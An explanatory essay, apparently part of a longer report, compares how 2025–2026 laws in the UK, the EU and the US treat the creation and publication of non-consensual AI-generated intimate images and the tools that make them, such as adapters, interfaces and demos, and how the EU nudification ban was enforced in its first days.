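In England and Wales, it is a crime to intentionally create a fake intimate image of another adult that looks like a photograph or film, if that person does not consent and the maker does not reasonably believe that they do. The offence applies even if the maker never shows the image to anyone, so it covers someone who makes such an image at home by altering a colleague's photograph with a downloaded model. Enforcement still depends on the police finding out. A second offence covers asking for such an image, as some users did through Civitai's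 bounties. A request for a LoRA may fall outside it, since a LoRA is not an image. Both offences came into force on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*.

The European Union's Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, sets a lower minimum. By June 2027, member states must criminalise publishing manipulated sexual images of a person without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive does not require them to criminalise making such an image and keeping it private, though individual countries can go further.

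The main US law is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it mainly created new crimes related to publishing intimate images and new duties for online platforms. The crimes cover AI-made "digital forgeries" realistic enough to function like the real thing (Rogers, 2026). They do not cover a picture of an adult that never leaves its maker's computer. US law on CSAM is stricter, since even a failed attempt to generate it is a crime.

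### Duties to remove pictures

Under the Take It Down Act, a platform must remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. MultiState's *Congress Follows the States in Criminalizing Sexual Deepfakes* explains that covered platforms include public websites and apps that primarily provide a forum for user content. The duty took effect on 19 May 2026. By then the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, had sent warning letters to at least 15 companies, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*.

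A sharing site such as Civitai probably counts as a covered platform, because its users supply most of the content. If an adapter's page displayed an explicit picture of a real woman, she could have the picture removed. The adapter is a file of weights, not a picture, so the removal duty does not clearly apply to it. People could keep downloading the file and making new pictures of her, and she would have to find and report each one they published.

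The United Kingdom has also legislated for a 48-hour removal duty, with personal criminal liability for people who fail to comply, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII does serious harm but calls the US law "a weapon of mass censorship". A short deadline does give platforms a reason to delete lawful pictures when they are unsure whether a picture is legal, because checking takes time and leaving up an illegal one can bring a penalty. Miers also describes the October 2023 case that led to the Act, in which classmates of two high school students used "nudify" tools on photographs from the students' social media profiles. Congress responded with rules about the resulting images, but the Act's two main parts don't cover the makers of such tools.

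As of March 2026, no US federal law specifically targeted the generators, probably partly because a rule about publishing a certain kind of image is easier to define than one about software with many uses. A ban on distributing code would also probably face a free-speech challenge, since even the removal duty has drawn criticism on those grounds. US authorities have used other powers against some of the trade and, according to The Next Web, have seized sites hosting deepfakes.

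### The EU's ban on systems

In late December 2025 the social network X added picture editing to its chatbot Grok. Users then made and shared large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). According to Euronews (2026), EU law had so far treated deepfakes mainly as a matter of privacy and transparency, and Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, spoke of a perceived gap in the law.

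The European Commission had already proposed a bill to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The bill did not ban such tools, but the Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament each added a ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The two institutions' presidents signed the final text on 8 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

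The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that generate CSAM. The person or company that releases a system, called the provider, breaks either ban in one of two situations:

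1. The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

An app advertised for undressing people in photos falls under the first rule. A general photo editor that undresses anyone on request could fall under the second, even if its maker never mentions sex.

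The Regulation's introduction gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and responding to reports. To be adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the risk, including when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways that take little technical work. Stable Diffusion's first filter, which users could easily disable, would have had difficulty meeting this standard.

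The ban on NCII does not cover cartoons, pictures of invented people, or changes to an existing intimate picture that do not make it more revealing or explicit, such as a new background. Consent makes a realistic picture lawful, but a provider whose system is intended for intimate pictures of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. Asking the uploader to tick a box would probably not be enough.

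### Open-source releases under the EU ban

The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its other duties, but not from its prohibitions. Someone who gives a system away can also be a provider, according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Volunteers may still fall outside the rules on placing a system on the market, because those rules cover supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that publishes free weights to attract paying customers is engaged in such an activity, but it is less clear whether a hobbyist who accepts donations is.

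The Regulation mentions open-source releases in one place, in its rule on safeguards that people get around. The provider must then take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how it was released. A developer of open weights could publish a safer version and warn users, but the Regulation does not specify how much the developer must do.

The ban covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The ban may therefore not cover bare weights on a sharing site, even though it covers a demo built on them. It is also unclear what counts as a "significant technical modification". Training a LoRA took Creţu and colleagues 16 minutes, and loading someone else's takes a few clicks. If loading an adapter does not count as one, developers would have to plan for the adapters that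 users are likely to add.

The ban on using a system applies only to deployers who use it to make the prohibited material, so an accidental result is not a breach. The AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A private individual who makes NCII at home is therefore generally outside the EU ban, and only other laws, such as national criminal law, can apply. By contrast, the UK offence of creating an image covers private use.

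### The UK's offences for tools and files

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created an offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. It has been in force since 29 June 2026, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so the offence can cover an adapter or a set of weights as well as an app.

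A criminal court decides what the thing was for by considering how a reasonable person would see it in all the circumstances. The maker's own description is only one of those circumstances. For an adapter, the court could also consider its name, its sample pictures, the base model it was made for and the forum where someone posted it. GitHub's moderators similarly judge a project partly by its presentation and links.

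People charged with the offence have a defence if they can prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent others from using the thing to make such images without consent. The Act does not list these steps. A demo's author could point to filters on prompts, uploads and outputs. Someone who published an adapter could point to the training data or to checks on who downloaded it, but would have little control over its use after the download.

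Sites that store users' files are exempt if they did not know that a file was a generator when the user uploaded it, and if they promptly remove it or block access once they know. A report from a victim could therefore put a site's operator under pressure to delete a file within days. The exemption also makes more work for operators that examine adapters' weights, because they will learn of more illegal files that they then have to remove or block. An operator that never looks can more easily plead ignorance.

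A separate offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers anything made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Unlike the offence about adults, it also bans possession. Police who found such an adapter on a home computer could prosecute its owner without proving that the owner had generated an image. The accused has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect the file's purpose, or if they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

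The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed this offence as not in force on 25 August 2026. Also not in force was the offence of running or moderating an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse, which carries up to ten years in prison. That offence could apply to the operators of forums like the one where the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 models.

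A ban on possessing such generators could also stop researchers from studying them. The Act's defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies, and the communications regulator Ofcom and those who assist it. They don't mention charities or AI developers acting on their own. The government planned to give ministers a separate power to let chosen organisations possess such generators, for example to test what models can do. EU law also allows for testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but only where national law provides a defence. Without such permission, researchers have to use harmless stand-ins, as Africa and colleagues did.

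### Four cases

The table applies the newer laws to four kinds of software described in earlier sections. It covers adults only, and its judgements are based on the wording of the laws, not on court decisions.

| Case | EU ban on systems | UK offence on intimate image generators | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| General interface, such as ComfyUI | Unlikely for the program alone; unclear if it comes with a capable model | Very unlikely | Does not cover the program |
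| Pose-control extension | Unlikely | Very unlikely, unless its author presents it as a tool for such images | Does not cover the extension |
| Adapter trained on a real person's likeness | Unclear, since weights alone may not be a system | Depends on what a reasonable person would think it was for | Covers explicit sample pictures but probably not the file |
| Public demo without a filter | Likely if it readily undresses people | Possible, depending on its presentation and known use | Covers a picture only once someone publishes it |

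A general interface is the easiest case under UK law. ComfyUI can facilitate the creation of a fake intimate image, as can a graphics card, but advertising agencies and film studios use it, so a reasonable person would not think that Comfy Org supplies it for that purpose. Under EU law, its developer could argue that the program is not yet a complete AI system because it cannot make any picture until someone adds a model. That argument would be weaker for a package that installs an editing model and has no safeguards.

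A pose-control extension has many lawful uses, and its author has no obvious safeguard to add, because a filter can check very little in a pose skeleton. If someone repackaged the same code with instructions for putting real people into sexual poses, the UK offence could apply to the new package, but the original author would still have a good defence.

Under the UK wording, an adapter file can count, but a court would have to decide its purpose. An adapter of an actor would probably meet the test if it were posted with explicit samples on a forum for sexual deepfakes, but probably not if it were posted with ordinary portraits and a licence from the actor. A court could decide either way on the celebrity adapters that Civitai once hosted, which had harmless samples and no evidence of consent.

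The EU ban applies most clearly to the filterless demo, because its author has built a complete system and offered it to the public. If the demo undresses the person in a photograph after one plain request, as seven of the nine models in the AI Forensics audit did, the outcome is easy to foresee and reproduce. The main doubt is whether a hobbyist's free demo counts as commercial supply. In the UK, prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable person would regard the demo as supplied for making such images. This would be hard to show for a newly released photo restoration tool, but easier if its author had seen hundreds of abusive requests and kept it running unchanged.

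The host's position is less clear. Hugging Face stores the demo's code, which fits the UK exemption for stored information, but it also runs that code on its own computers, and the exemption does not mention running a program. In the EU, the author who publishes a demo under their own name looks more like its provider than Hugging Face does.

### Who should answer for a general tool

Many arguments against holding developers liable predate these laws and came up in the disputes over GPT-4chan and DeepFaceLab. The developers of a general tool cannot see what people do with it after downloading it, and most users may do nothing wrong. A company can pay lawyers to interpret "reasonable and adequate", but a volunteer may decide that publishing an extension is not worth the risk. Users would then lose a useful program, while people who wanted to abuse it could keep old copies or get them from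 developers abroad.

Both new laws address part of this objection. The EU law allows providers to develop a system's technical capabilities and requires reasonable rather than perfect safeguards. The UK offence depends on what the thing was supplied for. Neither law makes a developer liable simply because someone misused the software. However, vague standards can discourage people even if a court would eventually clear them, and the UK law requires the accused to prove that they took all reasonable steps.

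Those who want the law to act earlier argue that a removal duty helps the person in a picture only after it exists and they have found it, and by then others may have saved copies. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that "removing content after the harm is done" is not nearly enough. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *Sexualized images on X*, criticised X for blaming users' prompts after the Grok scandal. X had built the editing function and ran it on its own servers, so it could have blocked those requests before any picture existed.

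The two sides disagree less about a service like X's than about downloadable software. Lack of control is a good reason not to punish the developer of a general interface for a stranger's picture, but it doesn't excuse someone who runs a public editor, can read every request and leaves out a filter. Base models and likeness adapters are harder to judge because their developers lose control on release but choose the training data and how to present the file beforehand. The Next Web points out that banning one app leaves the underlying model available for another. Extending the ban to such models would deal with that problem, but it would also affect everyone who uses them lawfully.

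### Enforcement in the first days

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the European ban, and people can complain to them or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. On the ban's first day, the European Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps.

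NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU that afternoon. The sites had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline. The figures come from a German think tank, whose research Green members of the European Parliament commissioned to press for enforcement. Lena Schilling, a Green member whom deepfakes have targeted, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras.

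One afternoon is too short to judge the ban, since authorities need time to identify a site's owners and prepare a case. The Estonian site fits the expectation that sites under an EU country's law are easier to influence than those run from elsewhere, but it is only one example. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, and the final version may clarify some of the harder cases.
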